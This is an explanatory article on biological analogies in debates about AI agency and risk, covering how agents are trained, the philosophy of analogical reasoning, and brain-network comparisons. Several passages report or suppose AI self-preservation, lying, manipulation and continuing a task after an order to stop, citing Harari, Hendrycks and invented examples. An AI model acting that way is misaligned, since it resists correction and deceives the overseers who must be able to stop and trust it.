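# Biological analogies in debates about AI agency and risk

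## Which biological comparisons are made about AI agents, and what do they compare?

Biological analogies in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) start from something familiar in living things (the source), such as evolution, brains or animal drives, and draw a conclusion about AI systems (the target). Most concern whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, could escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI, compares it to a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless sure that it will not want to kill when grown (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also reasons from animals but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a 2024 interview, he argued that the desire to dominate belongs to social species and that engineers have little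 reason to build it into machines (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

### How developers build and run an AI agent

A current AI agent is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes a transformed total to the next layer. Researchers call the units neurons because brains loosely inspired them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

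The standard training method is gradient descent. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For every weight, a computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. In an invented example, a weight of 0.500 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.001 becomes 0.498. Training repeats this step many times, for all the weights at once.

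DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because the company released its weights with a long technical account (DeepSeek, 2026). Makers of the strongest models disclose much less. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

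Its training began with pretraining, in which the network learned to predict text. DeepSeek ran 33 trillion tokens through it. At each point, the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the basic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss falls from about 2.3 when p is 0.1 to about 0.7 when p is 0.5, so gradient descent, which reduces the loss, pushes the network towards better guesses. Predicting human writing well requires a grasp of grammar, facts, and a good deal about what people want and how they argue.

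Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant. DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist trained on worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Simple rules or test cases can score tasks whose answers are easy to check, and for other tasks DeepSeek had the model itself grade attempts against written rubrics. The company then used more than ten specialists as teachers for one model, which produced its own text while training moved its token probabilities towards theirs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same broad order, with pretraining followed by post-training towards the values in a written constitution.

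After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, while the content of its context window changes from moment to moment. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, which for DeepSeek-V4 can reach one million tokens. Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a request in a set format that names a tool, such as web search, and its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues from there, in a loop that can run for hours.

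DeepSeek-V4 keeps all its written reasoning in the context window during a session with tools, but in ordinary chat the system discards earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. A session does not change the model's weights unless developers later train on it. However, the software around the model, called scaffolding, can save notes and put them back into the context window another day.

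### Evolution, learning and culture

People who argue about AI often fail to distinguish three biological processes that shape what a person does. Evolution changes genomes over generations, as mutation produces variants and those that help their bearers leave more descendants become more common. It doesn't require any individual animal to learn anything. Learning changes the connections within one brain over one lifetime, and most of what an animal learns this way is lost when it dies. Culture passes skills, beliefs and values between individuals through imitation, teaching and, in humans, writing. It can spread between strangers, and it builds up over centuries.

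Different writers have compared each of these processes to AI training. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likens training to the evolution of humans from apes. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) draws a broader parallel between machine learning with large networks and the modern synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined natural selection to genetics. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to the comparison with evolution and prefers one with learning within a lifetime, since reward and prediction error keep training a human brain from birth onwards. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the comparison with culture, describing language models as learning the implicit values of humans from texts and feedback. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to the competition among AI systems and their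 developers rather than to training.

| Biological process | What changes | Matching part of AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of genomes | The mix of gene variants in a population, over generations | Training as a whole (Soares); competition among AI systems (Hendrycks) |
| Learning within one brain | Connections between neurons, within a lifetime | Training by prediction error and reward (Pope) |
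| Transmission of culture | Skills, beliefs and values that people share, over years to centuries | Pretraining on human text, and human feedback in post-training (*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*) |

Training appears in every row, but the choice of row changes what the finished model is compared to. If training corresponds to evolution, the model is like a newborn animal with inborn drives. In the second row it is closer to an educated adult, and in the third to someone who has absorbed a society's books. None of the three comparisons fits exactly. For example, animals' genomes pass on almost nothing of what the animals learned, whereas post-training starts from weights that hold everything the network learned in pretraining.

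### A working definition of agency

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in ways that tend to bring about some outcome. For example, an AI system asked to repair a program that fails its tests might read the error message, edit the code and run the tests again, then try another repair if the first does not work. Its actions change with the obstacles, but they keep leading towards the same outcome. A system can fit this description without being alive or conscious, and it can fit to a greater or lesser degree. A model hardly qualifies when it answers a single question, but qualifies much better when it has tools and several hours to work on a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes AI agents by what they do, as systems that pursue goals, often ones that users state in ordinary language, with the help of tools for memory, computer use and web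 browsing.

People dispute this definition. Some find it too broad, since a thermostat also acts repeatedly in ways that bring about an outcome. Others reserve the word for living things that act to keep themselves alive, or for minds with a will of their own, and regard even very capable AI as a tool. The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejected the tool view at Davos in January 2026, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He argued that a person decides how to use a knife, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Tubescript's transcript. The functional definition is useful for questions about risk because they concern what an agent does, such as deleting a company's files, whatever one thinks about its inner life.

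### The recurring comparisons

Some comparisons point to a likeness between AI and living things and others to a difference, and either kind can be used to alarm or to reassure. Harari uses a likeness to raise alarm. He says evolution has shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that AI agents have shown they can acquire the will to survive. Hinton raises alarm with a difference. In a January 2026 lecture, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he argued that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation and that this makes superintelligent AI inevitable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses a difference to reassure, arguing that AI has no built-in drive to maintain itself and takes its goals from users. Hinton's one hopeful proposal relies on a likeness that engineers would have to create. He wants companies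 to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares for people and protects them, according to Fortune (2026).

The table below lists the main comparisons. Inclusive genetic fitness, in the third row, is the extent to which an organism spreads copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

| Biological source | Claimed likeness or difference | Conclusion drawn | A named user |
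|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in people and animals | Difference: language models lack lasting memory | Models of this kind will not reach human-level intelligence by themselves | Yann LeCun |
| Learning and computation in brains | Difference: digital computation is superior | Superintelligent AI is inevitable | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Goals that evolution gave humans | Likeness: selection for inclusive genetic fitness produced people who do not aim at it | Training can produce capable AI that does not want what its makers intended | Nate Soares |
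| Bodily needs | Difference: AI has no body to maintain and no drive to do so | Scenarios in which selfish AI overpowers humanity deserve no worry | *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* |
| Survival instinct | Likeness: AI agents can come to want to survive | They will lie and manipulate | Yuval Noah Harari |
| Natural selection | Likeness: competition favours some AI systems over others | Selfish AI systems will spread at people's expense | Dan Hendrycks |
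| Dominance among social animals | Difference: the drive to dominate comes from evolution as a social species, and AI has no such history | More intelligent AI will still submit to people | Yann LeCun |
| A young predator in a human home | Likeness: harmless now, much stronger later | People should worry unless they can be sure of its adult aims | Geoffrey Hinton |
| A mother's care for her child | Likeness that developers could build in | A more intelligent AI could protect people | Geoffrey Hinton |

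In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of human-level AI should draw much more on animal and human intelligence, the only general intelligence that exists so far.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first version December 2025) provides the best evidence that such arguments recur beyond a handful of famous speakers. The study covers episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, which include long interviews with many scientists and technology executives. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model merged the results. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation. Of the 1,943 conclusions in the collection, 209 concerned existential risk, the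 possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The researchers counted 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral.

The models then grouped the chains by causal story. One optimistic story is that natural selection, not intelligence itself, gave humans their urge to dominate, and that AI lacks such drives because people design it, so it has no motive to threaten anyone. Five guests gave this argument, in six chains, tying it for third among the 38 optimistic stories on existential risk. The most common story, with ten chains, denied any credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another eight guests described AI as a tool without a will of its own. On the pessimistic side, six guests expected AI to become a kind of successor species, four feared minds too alien for people to understand, and one argued that competitive selection would favour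 aggressive or self-replicating machines.

These numbers are small and come from one programme whose host chooses the guests, so they cannot measure how common each argument is in the wider debate. They probably also undercount biological comparisons, because one that a guest used only as an illustration would not add a causal story to the count. Still, several people independently argued from a premise about evolution to a conclusion about extinction.

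The study also helps explain why biological analogies are so attractive in this debate. Among the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk, meaning those that did not depend on another disagreement, only 19.0% were about present facts, while 40.1% were about causes. Evolution offers an account of what causes a creature to want things, which facts about today's AI do not settle for AI systems. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence, or whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee. A network like DeepSeek-V4 fits neither description neatly, because its makers chose the data, the loss and the rewards, but gradient descent set the 1.6 trillion weights.

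A guest on the pessimistic side agreed with the five optimists that self-preservation helped evolved creatures survive and that an AI need not have it. The optimists concluded that AI would have no motive to harm people, but the pessimist concluded that self-preservation would depend on how developers design an AI's goals, and counted that as a safety risk.

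## When does a comparison support a conclusion, and when does a difference defeat it?

Philosophers of science have long studied disputes like the one between the podcast guests, mostly with examples from physics, medicine and archaeology. Their work helps distinguish comparisons that support a conclusion from those that only point out a resemblance.

### The form of an analogical argument

An analogical argument starts from likenesses that people accept and infers a further likeness that nobody has yet observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives the standard form:

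1. The source S resembles the target T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or a similar feature Q*.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that these planets might also support life.

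The usual terms for sorting the facts in such an argument go back to John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between source and target, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. In Hinton's comparison of AI with a tiger cub, the positive analogy is that both are fairly harmless at first and become much more powerful. The negative analogy includes the tiger's body and its inherited hunting behaviour. Whether a more powerful AI would want to harm people belongs to the neutral analogy.

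### Why counting likenesses fails

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill came close to doing this in the nineteenth century, when he reasoned that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9. But nobody has a principled way to count properties, since "has four legs" could be one similarity or four. The listed properties are also not a random sample, because advocates collect similarities and critics collect differences.

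In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example of an exact likeness that fails to support a conclusion. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (here, has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations have the same logical structure. Every swan or segment matches itself. If A matches B, then B matches A, and if B also matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that segments of the same length do too. Swans flock because of how they feed, breed and avoid danger, which has nothing to do with the logic of "same colour".

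Counting differences can be just as misleading. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, and so less like Antarctica. But this difference makes the case for life stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today, because cold hinders life.

People also tend to think of comparisons that share surface features with the situation at hand. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to invent a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Each situation had the same underlying structure as a scene in a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. The first animal people think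 of when discussing AI may therefore come to mind because of a surface resemblance.

### Causes in the source and differences in the target

In a 1966 book on models in science, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed looking at analogies in two dimensions. Here is Hinton's comparison in that layout:

| Tiger | AI system |
|---|---|
| Weak when young | Limited abilities in early versions |
| Much stronger when grown | Greater abilities in later versions |
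| Inherits hunting behaviour | Inherits no hunting behaviour |
| May kill its owner | May harm people? |

Horizontal relations are the likenesses and differences across each row. Vertical relations hold within a column, such as how strength and hunting behaviour together make an adult tiger dangerous. Hesse's causal condition requires that the vertical relations in the source be causal, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the target. She added that the target must not lack anything essential to those causal relations. Physicists once reasoned about heat as though it were a fluid, which helped them describe how heat spreads. But Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable because the theory of fluid flow depends on the amount of fluid staying constant, and physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

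Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including their colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, and he suggested that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the attraction to points, but the properties occurred together so regularly that he had good reason to propose an experiment.

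Bartha's own theory, the articulation model, keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but doesn't require them to be causal. First, the argument needs a prior association, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. Second, it needs potential for generalisation, meaning that the same connection could hold in the target. A critical disanalogy, a difference that removes something the connection depends on, rules out that potential.

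A piece of school mathematics shows how the requirements work. Of all rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a fixed total length? Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, begins with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c, so the area is

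x × y = x(c − x)

The slope of this expression is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2. Then y is also c/2, so the rectangle is a square. The proof uses the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and a theorem about finding the maximum of a function. Boxes have corresponding formulas, and a corresponding theorem covers functions of two variables. A box's extra dimension removes nothing that the proof needs, so the guess about the cube deserves to be taken seriously, and it is also correct.

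Bartha tests an analogy by checking its critical factors, which are the features of the source that are essential to the prior association. At least one critical factor must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. All other differences are irrelevant, however striking they look.

Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. Suppose someone infers from the tiger that a powerful AI will want to kill people. The inference fails because tigers kill largely because of inherited hunting behaviour, which AI systems do not have. Hinton's own conclusion is weaker: the owner of a tiger cub should worry unless sure that it will be safe when grown. This conclusion depends on a cub's behaviour while it is weak being a poor guide to its behaviour once it is strong. To defeat this argument, a critic has to show that the early behaviour of AI systems is a better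 guide than a cub's, and their lack of claws and a taste for meat does not show that.

### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton doubts that any general theory of analogy can succeed. He argues that philosophers keep adding conditions to their schemas but always leave some part of the judgement to intuition. Even requiring a causal connection between the shared property and the inferred one doesn't rule out bad arguments. Whales resemble fish in many ways, including living underwater, which is causally connected to having gills, but whales have no gills. Norton thinks only local facts can justify an inference, and these differ from case to case.

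Norton's clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon and later merge with the advancing sunlit part. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the sun before the plains do. However, Norton argues that the likeness to Earth contributes little to the inference. A person's head turning towards a lantern would have served as well for comparison. The inference depends on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies. Given that fact, geometry shows that the points of light are high ground and gives their height, which Galileo put at up to four miles.

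Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists and that Norton's account fits Galileo, but replies that researchers often reason well by analogy before they know any such covering fact. For example, several nineteenth-century physicists compared the light that atoms give off with the notes of a tuning fork, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since this was what they hoped to find out. The comparison eventually failed, but it was reasonable to test. Bartha concludes that general criteria can guide such reasoning without amounting to a logic, much as an advocate and a critic can argue productively about which features matter.

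The debate about AI mostly resembles the tuning-fork case. People who compare AI with evolution or animals rarely have an established law that covers both, though they would like to find one. That favours Bartha on method. But Norton is right about what would settle the matter, because only facts about AI systems can show whether the connection holds for them.

### Worth investigating or probably true

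A good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. Bartha calls such an idea prima facie plausible, and distinguishes this from having any particular probability. Darwin wrote in an 1860 letter that his analogy between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", and that the real test was how many facts it could explain.

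Rune Nyrup separates the two further in *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*. His example is the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, which George Gamow proposed in 1928–29. Gamow treated the particles in a nucleus like the molecules in a drop of water, held together by surface tension. The model predicted the binding energies of lighter elements reasonably well but not those of heavier ones, and Gamow soon turned to other problems. Ernest Rutherford called the model "imperfect and speculative", yet he and other physicists kept working on it. In 1938–39 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain nuclear fission. Nyrup argues that the analogy gave physicists a reason to work on the model, since they already knew how to do the mathematics of drops, but had not made the model probable.

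He uses a formula for the expected value of investigating a hypothesis H, which in simplified form is:

value of investigating = P(H) × V₁ + P(not H) × V₂ − cost

V₁ is the expected value of the inquiry if H is true, and V₂ is its expected value if H is false. Both allow for the chance that the evidence misleads. In an invented example, H has a probability of 5%, V₁ is 1,000, V₂ is 10 and the cost is 20. The net expected value is 50 + 9.5 − 20 = 39.5, so the inquiry is worthwhile even though H is probably false. A comparison that points to a catastrophe can also justify research without showing that the catastrophe is likely.

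Similarly, showing that something can happen does not show how often it happens. A single black swan proves that swans can be black, but not how many are. One species whose behaviour departs from what selection favoured would prove that such departures can happen, but estimating their frequency would require looking at many species, including unremarkable ones that nobody cites. Sometimes a single case does support a general conclusion. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can rightly expect the next to melt at the same temperature, because the chemist knows which conditions matter and has controlled them. Keynes observed that one or two cases can be "immensely significant" to a scientist who takes account of previous knowledge. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an animal's history relates to its goals that also applies to AI.

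### A three-step test

Researchers who test drugs or poisons on animals face the same problem. In a working paper on applying causal findings from one system to another, Reiss (2017) counts a difference as important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. When toxicologists judge whether a substance that poisons one species will poison another, differences in digestion matter, but differences in fur colour generally do not.

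Combining this criterion with Bartha's requirements gives a test for any claim that AI differs from living things:

1. **The cause in the source.** What produces the feature in the living thing?
2. **Its removal.** Does the difference take that cause away in the AI system?
3. **A substitute.** Could some other cause in the AI system produce the same result?

A real difference does not always defeat a comparison. A bird stays up because its wings push air downwards as they move through it, and flapping provides the motion. An airliner does not flap, but it flies because its engines drive its wings through the air. Someone who looked only at flapping would have found a real difference that matters to how birds fly, but would have wrongly concluded that an airliner cannot fly.

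The mistake is a fallacy that logicians call denying the antecedent:

- If A, then B.
- Not A.
- Therefore, not B.

If an animal flaps strong enough wings, it can fly. It doesn't follow that a thing without flapping wings can't fly, because there may be other ways to do it. The argument that an AI won't protect itself because it has no survival instinct fails for the same reason, since an AI might protect itself in order to finish a task.

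The inference becomes valid if the first premise is "B only if A". Anyone who cites a biological difference as reassurance about AI therefore has to defend this stronger premise by showing that nothing else in the AI system could cause B. This is sometimes possible. In an invented case, a plant is harmless until bacteria in a cow's stomach turn one of its ingredients into a poison. People lack these bacteria. If toxicologists also check that no human enzyme makes the same poison from the ingredient, and that the plant contains nothing else harmful, they have good grounds for calling it safe for people. Without those checks, they know only that the cow's case gives no evidence of danger to people.

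Finding a substitute can also be too easy, because with enough imagination one can think of a possible cause for almost anything. A merely possible cause doesn't make the result probable. The alarmed side has to say what the substitute is and give evidence that it operates in AI systems, strongly enough to matter and with nothing else counteracting it. Otherwise, both sides can keep their conclusions whatever the facts are. A clear statement of the argument helps, but critics complain that they often don't get one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to people who fear that the three writers' work on AI will destroy the world, and they say they found "no standard argument to respond to".

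The same questions apply to a claimed likeness. It supports the conclusion if what causes the effect in the source is also present in the target, although something else in the target might still block the effect. A likeness that has no part in the cause, as with swans and line segments, does not support the conclusion.

### How far an uncertain comparison should move a belief

The test rarely gives a clear yes or no, because people are often unsure whether a comparison is relevant. Probability theory shows how this doubt weakens the evidence. The numbers in the following example are invented.

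Suppose that researchers suspect that a certain reward scheme makes AI agents carry on with a task after an order to stop. They give this hypothesis, H, a probability of 50%. A new experiment then finds that rats trained with a similar scheme carry on after a stop signal. Call this result E. If rats are a good guide to AI in this respect, E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of H:

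P(H given E) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

Now suppose that the researchers think there is only a 30% chance that rats are relevant. If they are not, then the result has a probability of 0.6 whether H is true or false. The overall probability of E is then:

- if H is true: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69
- if H is false: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51

Bayes' rule now gives 0.345 / 0.600, or 57.5%. The experiment is the same, but it moves the researchers' belief by 7.5 percentage points instead of 25. The answer is also the average of 75% and 50%, weighted by the 30% chance of relevance and the 70% chance of irrelevance. (This shortcut works here because the rat result is equally likely in both cases, so it gives no information about whether rats are relevant.)

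If the researchers later find a critical difference between rats and AI agents, the chance that the comparison is relevant falls towards zero and their belief returns to 50%, but not below it. Refuting an argument for danger removes only the support that argument gave, unless the refutation also provides evidence of safety.

The example needs a new experiment because Bayes' rule describes how to respond to new evidence. Most analogies in the AI debate draw on facts that everyone already knows. Someone who has always known that tiger cubs grow up has no reason to raise a probability each time somebody mentions it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one of the main obstacles to treating analogies as evidence. One response, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon favoured, is to let analogies help set the starting probability, before the evidence comes in. Keynes thought it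 comes from analogy in most ordinary cases. If so, a person's conclusion depends heavily on which analogy they start from.

### Analogies in place of models of AI

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) collects comparisons of AI with alien species, engineered viruses, corporations and a sorcerer's apprentice, among others. Matthew Barnett argued that such analogies suggest to listeners that the speaker has a specific, credible model of how AI works when the speaker has none, and that people choose them for the picture they evoke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, had compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and attack its keeper when grown. Barnett asked why a golden retriever would not have been an equally valid choice. He accepted that the chimpanzee illustrates a logical possibility, but saw no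 reason to treat it as a guide to what is likely.

Barnett rejected some uses of analogy but accepted comparisons that explain a new concept or illustrate an idea. He was also willing to use analogies as cases in a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate a frequency, but he wanted people to look for all the relevant cases and not just the alarming ones. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes cigarettes as an example to give someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. This modest use of analogy shows that such technologies exist, but leaves open whether AI is one of them.

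Readers who defended analogies replied that Barnett had no detailed model either. The systems that people worry about most do not exist yet, and he based his own forecast of gradual, well-supervised development on what he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader argued that this extrapolation was also informal reasoning by comparison, with assumptions that were harder to see. Another defended the chimpanzee analogy as a reminder that early appearances can deceive, and suggested that writers compare rival analogies and explain which fits better.

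The defence is strongest for systems far more capable than any that researchers can now examine, and much weaker for present AI agents, which researchers can train, test and alter in experiments. Neither point answers Barnett's objection about selection, because a lack of direct evidence makes it reasonable to compare AI with animals but doesn't justify choosing only chimpanzees.

Direct evidence can make an analogy redundant. Suppose experiments establish that every system with property P also has property Q. If an AI system has P, we can conclude that it has Q without referring to the animal that first suggested the rule. For example, researchers who know how a training method produces a certain behaviour, and know that a model was trained that way, can predict the behaviour without comparing the model to rats. Finding the same behaviour in rats would not strengthen the prediction, nor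 would physical differences between rats and the model weaken it.

A comparison is more useful when we know which factors determine an outcome but not how to calculate it from them. A buyer may know that a used car's age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together determine what it is worth to her, without knowing how to calculate that value. If she knows what one car is worth to her, she can infer that another car matching it in all six respects is worth the same.

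Knowledge of AI systems usually falls well short of even that, which creates a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Judging whether an animal is a good guide to a target requires knowing whether they differ in relevant ways, but researchers study the animal because the target is hard to study. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals to people, proposes a partial solution called comparative process tracing, which compares the causal process in the two systems and does not require complete knowledge of the target. For AI, this means asking at which stages a biological process and a training process are alike, and checking those stages directly where experiments allow.

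## Are AI minds alien, or do trained networks come to resemble brains?

Two opposing arguments about AI risk depend on how closely neural networks resemble brains. One is that engineers build networks so differently from brains that the networks' preferences will be alien, and people will fail to foresee them. The other is that training on human writing makes networks human-like and therefore easier to predict. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* leans towards the second when it describes language models as learning people's implicit values from text.

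Someone can expect an AI to have alien preferences without attributing them to how its network is wired. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict alien drives in their 2025 book, but AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) traces this prediction to training, which shapes behaviour indirectly, as evolution did. The claim that AI minds are alien because of their wiring therefore needs separate support.

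### Biological and artificial neurons

Biological neurons are much more complicated than the units of an artificial network. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, receives thousands of inputs through synapses, which are junctions spread along its branches, or dendrites. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that changes the voltage of the receiving cell. If the voltage rises high enough, the receiving cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond.

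Brain wiring also runs in loops. Pyramidal neurons in the cortex receive sensory information and feedback from higher areas in electrically separate parts of the cell. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards copied this arrangement in an artificial network in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017). A typical language model sends signals through its layers in one direction, and its output returns to the first layer only as the next token. A brain also uses far less power than a server full of AI chips.

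Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, compared artificial and biological neurons by training artificial networks to imitate simulated neurons. They began with a textbook simplification, a neuron that adds up its inputs and spikes when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. They then used a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, including all its dendrites. They fed it random input patterns and trained networks to predict, from the same input, whether the cell would spike in each millisecond. This took seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in all. The published version (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers.

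Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses that pass much more current when the membrane around them is already active. The effect of one input therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate the neuron. Human neurons appear to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of equal size predicted simulated human cells less accurately than simulated rat cells.

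These results concern simulated cells, and nobody knows how much of this capacity real brains use. They still suggest that counting one biological neuron as one artificial neuron underestimates the computing power of brains. St Jules (2021) drew roughly that lesson in a discussion forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*.

The study has little bearing on motives. Dogs and wolves have the same kinds of neuron, yet dogs seek human company and wolves mostly avoid it. A developer could also reward one copy of a network for winning at chess and another for losing. Spikes and NMDA receptors help a mammal act on any motive it has, so they don't explain why it has one motive rather than another. This difference between brains and networks is therefore no reason to expect AI to have alien preferences. Chemicals such as dopamine are more likely to matter, because they affect what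 an animal learns to seek, but that is a difference in how brains learn.

### Predicting brain activity from a network

The argument that networks are human-like draws on recordings of human brain activity. According to *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, artificial networks predict these recordings surprisingly well, and some researchers conclude that networks and brains converge on similar representations and algorithms. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a network's units or in a brain.

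Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used a standard version of the method. They analysed scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The researchers gave the same text to language models and recorded the numbers in each layer at each word. For each of 416 brain regions, they then fitted a linear map:

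predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are the network's numbers, adjusted for the delay in blood flow. The fitting procedure chooses w values that keep the squared errors small, and it penalizes large w values to reduce the fitting of noise. Yang and colleagues fitted the map on eight of the nine scanning runs, used it to predict the ninth, and measured the correlation between prediction and recording. They repeated this with each run held out in turn. The average correlation is called the brain score.

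Martin Schrimpf and colleagues drew wide attention to such scores in 2021. They compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, and GPT2-XL, an early language model with about 1.5 billion weights, came first. On one dataset it accounted for 100% of the explainable variation, meaning what is left after allowing for noise. Even untrained models with random weights did well. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language.

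Some of these results depended on how the researchers chose their test data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the earlier study had shuffled its data, so sentences from one passage could land in both the training set and the test set. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring recordings are similar whatever a person is reading. The team built a model that encoded no language, only which moments were close together in time. In a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT2-XL did not significantly outperform this timing model on shuffled data from any of the three datasets. When they held out whole passages instead, the timing model's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero.

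Simple features explained most of what remained. The position of words and the rate at which they appeared accounted for over 80% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one dataset and nearly 100% in another. In the third, the figure was over 85% once the researchers added static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of the success of untrained GPT2-XL. Feghhi and colleagues found that a random network could carry such information because its units put out slightly positive values on average, so the total over a sentence grows with the number of words. Among models that use context, the link between next-word prediction and brain score also disappeared.

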